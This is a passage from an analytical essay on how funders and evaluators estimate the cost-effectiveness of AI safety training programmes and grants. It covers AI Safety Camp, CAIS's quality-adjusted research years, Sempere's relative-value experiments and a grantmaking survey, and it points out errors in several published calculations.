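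Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, acknowledged this in the comments on the fundraising appeal *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* and advised readers to take the assessment "with a grain of salt". Another organiser pointed out that the payment was a one-off, but a commenter replied that this helped only a little, because evaluators feel indebted to whoever pays them and will want other clients.

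Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 people (about 10%) responded. Four respondents (five in a later passage of the assessment) called the camp pivotal, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings are the most likely to answer a survey, so Holton and Yagudin gave more weight to public records. They looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and had taken place long enough ago for later work to have appeared.

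They found 21 people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

From this they estimated, with 70% confidence, that future camps would turn 5 to 10% of participants into new researchers. The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, so each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. The summary gives only the two middle figures, $12,000 (the small budget at 5%) and $30,000 (the large budget at 10%). AI Safety Camp quoted the same two figures to donors as a preliminary result.

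Most of the tenfold spread comes from the budget, which varies by a factor of five. The conversion rate varies by only a factor of two, which is too little. With 8 cases in 101, chance alone gives a 70% range of about 6 to 11%, so the published range barely allows for Holton and Yagudin having misjudged some of the eight.

### Would they have come anyway?

A participant with no earlier research experience might have become a researcher without the camp, because people who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety. Holton and Yagudin listed this among the possible problems with their estimate. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, a review that the organisers did not commission, notes that several participants left the camp with ideas they were excited to work on, but that the camp selects people who are already becoming more involved. Holton had expected nearly all the participants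 to be heading into the field anyway, and was surprised by how many seemed to have changed direction.

The table recomputes the cost under looser and stricter assumptions, for 100 participants a year.

| Who counts as a new researcher | Share of participants | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who first published after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) | $2,900 | $14,400 |
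| Only those without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Half of those eight | 4 of 101 (4.0%) | $15,200 | $75,800 |
| Only survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, out of all participants | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | $37,400 | $186,800 |

Holton and Yagudin calculated the 1.6% but set it aside. It is too pessimistic, since it assumes that the camp converted none of the 225 people who didn't answer. Halving the eight is a guess, but a reasonable one, because everyone in the group had sought out the subject. It puts the lower cost at about 1.3 times the summary's $12,000 and the higher at about 2.5 times its $30,000.

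The strict rows may also miss people. An employee of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, commented on the appeal that there was a good chance they would never have entered the field without the camp, and that four of the six people on their team had attended one. Holton and Yagudin's count would have excluded any of them who already had research experience.

The cost covers only the organisers' budget. Abramovitch counted video makers' unpaid time as a cost, and doing the same for the camp's participants would make its estimated cost much higher. If 100 participants each gave 100 hours worth $20 an hour, their time would come to $200,000, more than three times the smaller budget.

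### Past camps and future camps

Holton and Yagudin applied a rate from three past camps to camps that had not yet happened. Oliver Habryka, who had considered a later camp for the LTFF, thought this was unsafe. He was excited about only a small fraction of the people who would lead its research projects, and he considered the project leads markedly worse than in earlier years. He recommended against a grant, although he still felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps. The camp had also grown from 32 participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth, and a larger programme may convert a smaller share of its participants.

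Linda Linsefors, who organises the camp with Ellen, defended the lower bar. Anyone can apply to lead a project, and she accepts applicants with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how the work would reduce the risk, and no large downside. She thinks the solution to AI safety may be something nobody has thought of yet, so she wants people to follow their own ideas. Her approach is hits-based giving applied to training, and Habryka's low opinion of most projects doesn't refute it. Under that approach, the average number of converts is a poor measure of the camp's value.

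Another commenter objected that impact is heavy-tailed, so an evaluator should add up the research alumni produce rather than count alumni. The commenter found only two papers from 2022 or later among those the camp listed. Linsefors replied that the list covered only direct results of camp projects, and that most of the value came from what people did afterwards. She accepted that the tail mattered, but was unsure how well the most successful alumni would have done without the camp. She had asked Arb to interview them for a second assessment.

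Holton and Yagudin didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research, but of the eight, they thought Fabien Roger, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was typical and Alex Mallen, then at the research group EleutherAI, was the most impactful. If one person accounts for most of a group's value, whether the camp was worth its cost depends mainly on whether that person needed it, and a rate of 7.9% doesn't show whether they did.

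### Cheaper than what?

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp's estimated cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher with the Long-Term Future Fund's "upskilling" grants, which pay people to learn the field. Those grants averaged $53,000 a year in the fund's database. They argued that even if every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, the camp would cost about the same or less per researcher.

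But $53,000 is an annual rate, and many people need less than a year. A six-month upskilling grant at that rate costs $26,500, which is within the camp's range. The comparison favours the fund because it assumes that all the fund's grantees succeeded. With the stricter rates for the camp and a realistic success rate for the grants, either could be cheaper.

Holton and Yagudin also compared paying an existing researcher for a year, at about $80,000, with creating a new one, at about $40,000. Holton guessed that creating researchers was the better use of money. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, a programme that pairs selected trainees with established researchers, called this a false equivalence because a funder can't have one without the other. If the same funder also pays the salary, the first year of the new researcher's work costs $120,000, 50% more than a year from an established one. If a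 university or company pays it, the funder gets all the later work for free. Holton and Yagudin had already made this last point, and had added that more researchers won't help a field that is short of money.

### CAIS's quality-adjusted research years

CAIS was not an independent evaluator, because it built its models to choose between programmes and ran several of them itself. The inputs came from its staff and from surveys of practitioners. CAIS said that most were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for secondary school students, were too busy to discuss the inputs for their programme, and CAIS says it compensated by leaning towards optimism.

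The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to stop AI systems from failing on inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model computes:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

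The integral runs over the 60 years after the programme starts. An hour of a professor's work counts as 10 hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's work counts as a tenth of an hour of a scientist's. Research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) has a relevance of 10, and work that CAIS thinks has little to do with safety has a relevance of 0. A year of research is worth 20% less for each year it is delayed. The programme's benefit is the participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

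In CAIS's simplest example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. With the programme, they work on adversarial robustness for 58 years instead of doing irrelevant work. With no other adjustments, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Cost per QARY |
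|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | $35 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | $310 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | $2,500 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | $2,900 |
| *Baseline: one scientist for a year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | $6,000 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | $7,000 |
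| *Baseline: one PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | $29,000 |
| MLSS, CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | $52,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | $209,000 |

The last column is arithmetic on CAIS's figures. CAIS had already discontinued MLSS, and expected the course that replaced it to do better.

The result for the social event is the hardest to believe. A commenter who went through the code calculated that it credits each attendee with about half a QARY, and CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The figure is so high because CAIS assumed that the event would shift attendees' research by about 0.05 on the relevance scale for the rest of their careers. With the 20% discount, a career counts as about five years, so the shift adds about 0.25 QARYs for a scientist and 2.5 for a professor, and professors made up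 a large part of the audience. The estimate therefore depends on whether an evening at a conference changes what people work on for decades. CAIS estimated such shifts by asking practitioners, admitted that this was "not a robust method", and recommended comparing participants' research before and after with that of a control group.

The commenter also noticed that the code divided by 400 attendees when its inputs implied about 312, though this error matters far less than the shift.

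### What drives the ranking

CAIS made its adjustments in stages and published the result of each stage in QARYs per $1 million. The results for the four student programmes show how much its judgements affect the estimates.

| Adjustments included so far | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chance of a research career, and in which job | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
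| Ability, and relevance of the research topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and the time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The programmes rank in the same order in every row. Stipends come first and Atlas last even before CAIS makes any judgement about ability, relevance or time, because stipends support far more students per dollar than Atlas, a fellowship that spent $9 million. The three professional programmes also keep their first-stage order, which follows their cost per participant: about $15 for the social event, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the contest. CAIS calls cost per participant the most important reason why all three beat the baselines of paying one scientist or one PhD student. It says no single factor explains the pattern among the student programmes. That is true of the size of the gaps, but cost per participant is enough to explain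 the order.

The weights most affect the size of the results and comparisons between different types of programme. CAIS thinks two plausible views about the relevance of research topics could lead to estimates of what a programme achieves that differ by a factor of a thousand. In its hypothetical example, a contest like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with $15,000 less in prize money and a topic of relevance 100 instead of 10, produces 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, 25 times as many as the real contest.

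Whether programmes for students or professionals are estimated to be more cost-effective depends on the time discount. At a 20% annual discount, research by an undergraduate who will finish a PhD in eight years is worth 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the same research done today. CAIS argues for discounting later research because young research fields grow exponentially, so early work shapes them most. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful once more advanced AI exists might instead value each later year 20% more. The student's research would then be worth 1.2⁸, or 4.3 times, the same research today, which is about 25 times the discounted value. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates, because its PhD students start research soonest, and joint last at very low ones.

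The baselines are also generous. The scientist in the table is assumed to be ten times as able as the average and to work on a topic with a relevance of 10, which gives 100 QARYs in a year, or 84 after adjusting for the discount and productivity. If a funder could hire only an average scientist, the year would be worth 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million. That would put direct hiring behind MLSS and well behind the student group. CAIS's conclusion that some programmes do better than hiring researchers therefore looks stronger with an average scientist as the baseline, but almost any programme would look better by that comparison. One commenter couldn't find where the code stored the factor of ten for ability, since every such setting in the files was 1.

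### AI Safety Camp on the same scale

A commenter on the Arb assessment asked how the camp would compare with CAIS's programmes. Holton estimated 333 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per $1 million, about the same as undergraduate stipends, by assuming that a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted years of work. The commenter replied that this was much too optimistic, because at CAIS's 20% annual discount rate even an endless career is worth only five years, and an engineer counts for a tenth as much as a scientist in the model. Holton then assumed that half of the camp's researchers become scientists, ignored the rest, and counted ten years of work as 4.5, which lowered the estimate to about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He added that it would halve again if the researchers took three years to start.

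The camp's estimate fell from 333 to about 38 within a few comments, although the camp itself had not changed. With the largest budget and the strictest count in the table above, the cost per researcher is $187,000, and the same conversion gives about 6, close to Atlas. Holton's conversion leaves out relevance, however. If the camp's alumni work on topics that CAIS would rate 10, the 38 becomes 380, ahead of all the student programmes. The calculation therefore can't be used to rank the camp among them.

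### MATS, ARENA and the introductory courses

Holton and Yagudin could find no estimate of how many researchers MATS adds to the field. Kidd said that an analysis of its alumni was on the way, but that the number of people MATS brings into the field was the wrong thing to count. MATS believes that much of its impact comes from helping people who might have entered AI safety anyway become competent sooner.

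Published cost figures for MATS are informal. An organiser of AI Safety Camp guessed $50,000 per participant, including stipends, compared with $600 to $3,000 for the camp. A forum commenter said that a figure of $100,000 was four to five times the actual cost of adding one more person to a cohort, which implies $20,000 to $25,000. Both estimates could be right, because the first is an average cost and the second a marginal cost. If MATS costs $50,000 per participant, it costs more per new researcher than the camp's $12,000 to $30,000, even if none of its participants would otherwise have entered the field. The case for MATS would then depend on it training better researchers or training them faster.

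CAIS's discount gives a rough value for bringing someone into the field a year earlier. If a career that starts now is worth five discounted years and one that starts next year is worth four, the gain is one discounted year. At $50,000 per person, that is 20 QARYs per $1 million before weighting for ability or relevance, about the same as MLSS. If the trainees had twice the average ability and worked on topics with a relevance of 10, the figure would be 400. According to Kidd, MATS accepted about 15% of its applicants, so a higher weight for ability is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

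The organisers of the 2022 AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course, an introductory course that now belongs to BlueDot Impact, published a cost of £440 per student and compared how many participants worked on AI safety before and after it. They were evaluating their own course, and their comparison counts everyone who moved into the field, including people who would have done so anyway. At the conversion rate that Arb assumed for the camp, each new researcher from the course would cost £4,400 to £8,800, but there is no particular reason to expect a reading course and a research project to have the same rate.

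ARENA, which trains research engineers for AI safety, has also reported its own results for one round in *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*. Li, JamesH and Fox, who wrote it, are from the programme, so they are no more independent than the course organisers.

Many researchers go through more than one of these programmes. A commenter on the Arb assessment described leaving a job, spending four months on an AI Safety Camp project while taking AI Safety Fundamentals, attending MATS twice and then doing a year of independent research on a grant. Each programme could truthfully report having helped to produce that researcher, so a donor adding up their reports would count one person three times. Kidd suggested judging each programme by how well it does its own part. Linsefors rejected the idea of a pipeline with fixed stages, because people join the camp at every point in their careers, and someone who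 had led a project one year joined another person's project the next. She had asked Arb to deal with the overlap by asking alumni which programme had mattered, which would determine how to divide the credit. But if the camp got all the credit for the commenter, its cost per researcher would leave out MATS, where most of the money for their training was spent.

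## Do evaluators agree on how much one project is worth compared with another?

Holton's figure for AI Safety Camp fell almost tenfold because converting researchers into research years took a series of guesses. Sempere had the same problem in 2021, when he looked for a unit that would fit think tanks, a forum and a food-research group, and did not settle on one. One way to avoid the problem is to estimate how many times more valuable one project is than another, without using a unit. Someone who has no idea how many lives a workshop saves may still feel able to say that it did three times as much good as last year's.

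An evaluator's comparisons can contradict one another. Suppose she says that a course is worth 10 papers and a video is worth 20 courses, which implies that the video is worth 200 papers. When she compares the video with a paper directly, she says it is worth 25. Her ranking is the same, but her two values for the video differ by a factor of eight. A funder choosing between paying for the video and paying for 50 papers would pick the video based on the first value and the papers based on the second.

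### Ten prize-winning posts

Sempere first tried comparing projects by himself. *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (Sempere, 2021) estimates the value of ten posts from 2017 and 2018, and often of the projects they described, in his own unit, the quality-adjusted research paper (QARP).

| QARPs | What is worth that much | Sempere's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | A thoughtful comment | A comment on the details of setting up a charity |
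| 0.001 | A good blog post | A post on influence over short and long AI timelines |
| 0.01 | An excellent blog post | *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* |
| 0.1 | A fairly valuable paper | *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* |
| 1 | A particularly valuable paper | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* |
| 10 to 100 | A research agenda | The Global Priorities Institute's agenda |
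| 100 to 1,000 or more | A foundational popular book | *Superintelligence* |
| 1,000 or more | Foundational research | Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* |

He judged each post within its own field and did not try to compare animal welfare with AI safety. The scale is therefore more useful for comparing two posts on the same subject than for comparing posts across the whole list.

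Sempere based his estimate for a review of AI safety charities by the forum writer Larks on the donations it had influenced, which he believed were between $100,000 and $1 million. The organisation Larks preferred had turned $3 million into 12 papers or projects, or $250,000 each. If the review moved $300,000, it paid for slightly more than one paper, worth about 0.12 QARPs. Sempere thought such an organisation's other work was worth 2 to 20 times as much as its papers, and a factor of six brings the total to 0.84. He gave Larks a third of the credit, with the rest going to the donors and the charities, and took off up to half in case the money would otherwise have gone to a similar charity. Taking off a quarter leaves 0.21 QARPs, or about two fairly valuable papers. His published range was 0.04 to 0.8.

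Dividing by three is a rough version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit for a result among the participants so that their shares add up to the whole. It prevents the double counting that affects the training programmes, but the evaluator has to decide who counts as a participant. The prize-winning posts included a report on a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it goes. Misha Yagudin, one of the commenters, pointed out that about 30 people had entered the lotteries that year. He reckoned that dividing the credit among them would leave a share of 3 to 10%, compared with the 30 to 50% Sempere had used.

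Yagudin also found it odd that $100,000 in lottery grants scored 0.5 to 4 QARPs, five to ten times as much as a review that may have moved more money. Sempere agreed. Giving the review full credit would raise its score to between 0.1 and 2 QARPs, and he attributed the rest of the gap to the promise of young organisations, the high cost of AI safety papers and further error.

Sempere later counted significant errors in at least three of the ten evaluations, all found by commenters. He had scored a hiring round at the Effective Altruism Foundation as a loss because of the time it took applicants, and missed what the foundation had learned from it, which contributed to its move to London. He had assumed that hardly anyone acted on a post criticising the charity Cool Earth, but a commenter had often seen people cite it. He had also written that the lottery report could hardly have done harm,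 although it might have drawn donors and staff to ALLFED from better projects. The commenter who raised this last point thought substantial harm unlikely and said the objection might be a nitpick, so only the first two errors clearly change an estimate. Sempere called the error rate "quite brutal" and thought the true rate might be higher.

He also made slips that he did not list. His text values the hiring round at −0.07 to −0.005 QARPs, but his summary table has +0.005 at the upper end, which would allow for a small benefit. The range for a project to start a meat-substitute company is 0 to 0.02 in the text and 0.001 to 0.05 in the table.

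### Six people and fifteen works

A year later, Sempere asked six people to compare 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Shannon's paper (*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, 2022). An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The app chose the pairs with a sorting algorithm, which prevented circular rankings (A above B, B above C and C above A) and meant that nobody had to judge all 105 possible pairs. Each person took one to two hours.

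The six ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse valued the top work about 130,000 times as highly as the bottom one, a range of 5.1 powers of ten. Gavin Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion, or 12.6 powers of ten. The average range was 7.6 powers of ten. Sempere's QARP scale covers seven, from a thoughtful comment to Shannon's paper.

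Leech defended his range by comparing a wiki stub with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI. He said the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points, a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude. Another commenter, Hauke Hillebrandt, cited an essay arguing that many charities differ by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and by less than five within a field. Both could be right, because the essay concerns what charities can expect to achieve, while Leech was judging what finished works had achieved. Results can differ much more than reasonable expectations did beforehand. But Leech's multiplication is right only if value is proportional to each of his three factors.

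Individual evaluators were inconsistent too. Yagudin's answers implied that one work was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when the app showed him the two together, he said 33. Leech took care to be consistent and mostly was, but his answers implied that one work was either 10 or 50,000 times as valuable as another, depending on which answers are used.

Sempere reconciled such answers by taking the geometric mean of the values given by every chain of comparisons that rises in value at each step (for two numbers, the geometric mean is the square root of their product). His method makes the course worth 10 papers and the video about 71. Ryan Carey suggested another reasonable method in the comments, placing all the works on one logarithmic scale in the positions that best fit all the answers. That makes the course worth 5 papers and the video 50, with each of the evaluator's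 three answers off by a factor of two.

Combining the six people's estimates gives the most influence to the person with the widest scale. If five people put a ratio at 10 and the sixth puts it at 10 billion, the geometric mean is about 316. Sempere planned to correct for this in the next exercise by converting each person's answers into shares of their total.

Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined judgement as a unit of research value, so that forecasters could predict how the group would rate a new project and a funder could pay accordingly. He gave up on this for the time being after seeing the answers. They might have been better if participants had spent longer on them, and some participants were unsure what "value" meant. Linch Zhang, who took part, said he had little intuition for how much difference a work had made unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the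 impact depends on whether some specific chain of events happened. Sempere guessed that grantmakers are just as inconsistent. He did not test any funder's staff, but he expected his six participants to influence several million dollars in grants.

Psychologists and economists have long asked people how many times more valuable one thing is than another. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces such questions back to Louis Thurstone in 1927, and warns that they are harder to answer than questions about which of two things is better. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, discusses how to estimate values from answers like the ones Sempere collected. Better statistical methods can reduce the noise in people's judgements but can't show whether the judgements are right.

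### Nine grants from Open Philanthropy

Leech had proposed that participants discuss their largest disagreements and then answer again. In September 2022, Sempere did this in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, with nine real grants and six people, four of whom had taken part in the earlier exercise. They estimated what each grant had achieved compared with a world without it, using ranges instead of single numbers.

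Participants first used the app, then compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and each reference grant with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. The two methods often gave 90% ranges that did not overlap, even for the same person and grant. For example, if someone's two ranges are 10 to 100 and 500 to 1,000, at least one of them is far too narrow. Sempere thought most of the ranges were too narrow, perhaps because some people had estimated an average outcome instead of the full spread.

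After an hour's discussion, the estimates mostly agreed. On a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100 units, one person's final range for one grant was 0.1 to 1,000, another's was −16 to 54, and the other four people's ranges lay between 20 and 233. All six ranges overlap, but this is weak evidence of agreement because one spans four powers of ten and another includes negative values, meaning harm. The published figures are means for before the discussion and medians for after it, so they don't show exactly how much anyone's estimates changed. Sempere considered the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since people may have shared what they knew or simply deferred to one another. He suggested having a separate group evaluate the same grants independently, which would be a much better test.

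Most participants agreed that a few grants held most of the value and that several were nearly worthless. Before the discussion, one participant estimated that 71% of the total value came from a grant to Oxford for research on the politics of AI, which supported GovAI, and 21% from a scholarship grant for two researchers, leaving about 8% for the other seven grants. The Oxford grant was $429,770, less than 11% of the money, so by this estimate it was very cost-effective.

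The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere guessed that effective altruist funders make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that evaluating all of them this way would take 0.5 to 2 full-time evaluators. But for important decisions, he recommended setting out each step by which a grant might reduce risk, and he did a quick example for GovAI.

He assumed a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it is built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the builder. He also assumed that GovAI's work would raise the chance of this going well from 50% to 55%. He reported that GovAI reduces existential risk by 0.081 percentage points, but multiplying his figures (0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05) gives 0.162 points. He seems to have also multiplied by the initial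 50%, which the five-point rise already takes into account. When he replaced the single guesses with ranges, he reported 0.52 points, but the ranges he printed give an average of about 0.05, roughly a tenth of that. He then valued GovAI at $7.2 billion to $72 billion, using a different figure, 0.72 points, and Zhang's estimate that funders should pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 points.

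Even at 0.05 points, the same price gives a value of $500 million to $5 billion, far more than GovAI's budget, so his conclusion that it was an outstanding opportunity still holds despite the errors. The weak point is the five-point rise, which he based mostly on DeepMind having hired Allan Dafoe, GovAI's former leader. The example also supports his argument for explicit steps, because readers can find these mistakes in his published inputs but could not check an answer of "71%".

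### Ratios as a program

In *Relative value functions*, Gooen proposed a format for storing such comparisons. An evaluator writes a short program that takes any two items and returns a range for how many times as valuable the first is as the second. It is fairly easy to compare two conferences, but harder to compare a conference with a forum post. If the evaluator instead values every item in one common unit, uncertainty about that unit hides how sure they are about the easy comparison.

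In Gooen's example, a dollar given to an average person might buy anything from 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, and five dollars might buy 0.005 to 500. Someone who saw only those ranges and treated them as unrelated would estimate about a one-in-three chance that the single dollar is worth more. A program that stores the ratio between the two values would correctly return about five.

The program calculates every ratio from the same few inputs, so one person's answers can no longer contradict each other as Yagudin's did. But two people can still write programs whose ratios differ by a factor of a thousand. Gooen acknowledged that writing and reading such programs takes special skills and new software, and that scoring them as forecasts would probably require a panel of judges. He hoped language models might write some of the programs.

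By November 2023, the link to Sempere's app had stopped working, and QURI has since gone into maintenance mode. FutureSearch's 2026 forecasts don't provide ratios between projects, because they use a different test for each proposal. No exercise since 2022 seems to have asked several people to value the same grants against one another.

### Fifty answers about AI safety work

The largest sample is from a survey about types of work rather than particular grants. Scott Alexander, a blogger who also makes grants, asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to value various goods against each other. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* covers 50 responses, after Alexander excluded 11 others, mostly for failing a comprehension question. His base unit was one additional technical alignment researcher from a programme like MATS. In 2025, Abramovitch and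 Chen cited the survey as a model for putting different kinds of work into common units.

One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answers made one researcher worth $125,000 of such money. Commenters worked out further ratios from the medians, which can all be converted to the same scale:

| Good | Worth in researchers | Worth at $125,000 per researcher |
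|---|---|---|
| One typical AI policy person | 0.7 | $90,000 |
| One AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| One good maker of explanatory videos | 2 | $250,000 |
| One technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| One extraordinary policy person | 15 | $1.9 million |
| Improving one large AI company's safety policy by 5 points | 20 | $2.5 million |
| Improving US AI policy by 5 points | 65 | $8.1 million |

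Alexander warned that the $125,000 came from a wide range of answers, and recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point. Splitting the respondents by policy and technical experience, or giving more weight to those he trusted, made little difference. A commenter who analysed the raw answers found that people who valued one kind of policy work tended to value the others, and that the same was true within outreach and within technical work. This suggests that people understood the questions, but not that their valuations were accurate.

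The ratios in the table may also differ from what most respondents think. Suppose one respondent values an academic and a journalist at 1 researcher each, a second values both at 5, and a third values the academic at 5 and the journalist at 1. The medians are 5 for the academic and 1 for the journalist, so the table would show the academic as five times as valuable, although two of the three respondents think they are equal.

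The US policy figure was the most disputed. One commenter found it absurd to value a 5% improvement in US AI policy at only 13 academics, since the government can bind every leading American AI company. Another replied that the best think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million and seem influential, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. Part of the dispute was about how the question defined improvement. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* defines a 5-point improvement as moving the middle of the range of possible policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile of what the respondent considers good. Someone who thinks all the likely policies are about equally bad will see little value in that, however important they think government is.

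The $125,000 is also an estimate of what a typical graduate is worth rather than what it costs to train one. A commenter on the survey implied that adding one person to MATS costs $20,000 to $25,000, which would make expanding the programme look like a bargain. Others objected that the last person admitted is worth less than the typical graduate Alexander had asked about, and that many students had already spent dozens to hundreds of hours learning the field. The first commenter answered that mentors choose by different criteria, so a larger group need not be weaker. Even at half the typical value, the last student admitted would be worth over $60,000.

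### When a rough ratio is enough

To choose between two grants, a funder only needs to know whether the ratio of their values is larger than the ratio of their costs. If one grant costs four times as much as another, and evaluators think it is worth between 10 and 1,000 times as much, they all favour it even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. If their estimates run from 1 to 100 times as much, they differ by the same factor but don't settle the choice. The nearly worthless grants are therefore probably the most useful result of the Open Philanthropy exercise, because a funder can decline to renew such a grant without knowing whether it achieved a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the best one.

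Ratios can't show whether the best grant was worth making, because they would stay the same if every grant achieved a tenth as much as the evaluators thought, or did harm in proportion to its supposed benefit. To decide whether to fund anything at all, an evaluator has to estimate at least one item's effect on something the funder wants. One participant in the Open Philanthropy exercise guessed that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%. If that guess is ten times too high, so is the estimated value of every grant compared with it.

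## Do fund managers put numbers on their own grants?

Fund managers know more about their own grants than the six people in Sempere's exercise knew about the Open Philanthropy grants they compared. A manager reads the application, asks people who know the applicant and later receives the progress reports. Deciding that a project deserves $30,000 rather than $60,000 is also a quantitative judgement, even if the manager never writes down what the money should achieve. The LTFF's managers explained their early grants at unusual length, so readers can see how much of that judgement they turned into figures.

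### The 2019 write-ups

In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund explained 23 grant recommendations without estimating how much good the money would do. The figures in its explanations describe audiences and past activity, such as the 10,000 users and 120,000 predictions that the forecasting site Metaculus listed in its application.

Most of the reasons are based on the manager's opinion of the applicant. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and wrote that he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked to any of them. He expected researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to assess their work. Matt Wage wrote one sentence to justify $40,000 for Shahar Avin, who studies AI strategy through role-play, saying that the fund liked his past work and that several people it trusted recommended him.

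Habryka wrote far more, but he used the extra space to explain his doubts and why he overrode them. He thought Alex Turner's research on limiting AI systems' side effects was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He recommended $30,000 anyway, because researchers he trusted disagreed with him and because he admired the way Turner worked. For some grants, the only figures are dollar amounts. Metaculus asked for $150,000 and got $70,000 because Habryka worried that nobody worked on the site full time. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, got $150,000 because that seemed enough to spare it drastic cuts until the next round. The larger grant isn't a sign of greater confidence, since its size was based on what the center needed.

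Habryka came closest to a model in his case for a disputed $28,000 grant to buy mathematics olympiad participants copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. The applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, later co-wrote Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp. He had arranged for the organisers of the 2019 European girls' olympiad and the 2020 international olympiad to give the books as prizes to about 650 people. A private donor paid before CEA had decided whether to approve the grant.

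Habryka divided the grant's impact into three questions: how the book affects its readers, how promising olympiad participants are as readers, and whether the team could carry out the plan. He wrote that a substantial number of the community's top people, including some of the fund's managers, had come in through the book. He argued that olympiads select strongly for intelligence and that the participants are young enough to change their plans. He called the team's ability to carry out the plan the weakest link because he didn't know Yagudin, but the team was working with people who had distributed the book before.

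He put no number on any of these, though he could have made a rough calculation. The books cost about $43 per participant. Arb later estimated that each new researcher from AI Safety Camp cost $12,000 to $30,000, so the grant would have had to add one or two researchers to do as well. If a new researcher is worth $125,000, the median answer in Alexander's survey, one for every 2,900 readers would cover the cost. Either calculation should count only researchers who would not otherwise have found the book, which is free online and by Habryka's account had hundreds of thousands of readers.

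The only estimate of value in the next round covered the round as a whole. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Habryka wrote in August 2019 that the new grants were, very roughly, 25% less cost-effective than those of April. Taken literally, the $415,697 paid out in August would achieve about as much as $312,000 had in April. He didn't explain how he arrived at the 25%, and he warned that readers who added up his criticisms of single grants would underrate the round.

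Some applicants proposed measures of their own. Gooen planned to track user activity and votes on LessWrong for his forecasting software. The organisers of AI Safety Camp counted two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts from past camps, but acknowledged that it was hard to tell what would have happened without them. Helen Toner, another manager, recommended $60,000 for HIPE, a group that advises British civil servants on their careers, although HIPE had no robust way of tracking its impact. She hoped for a fuller evaluation if HIPE asked for more money.

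### What a score of 2.9 means

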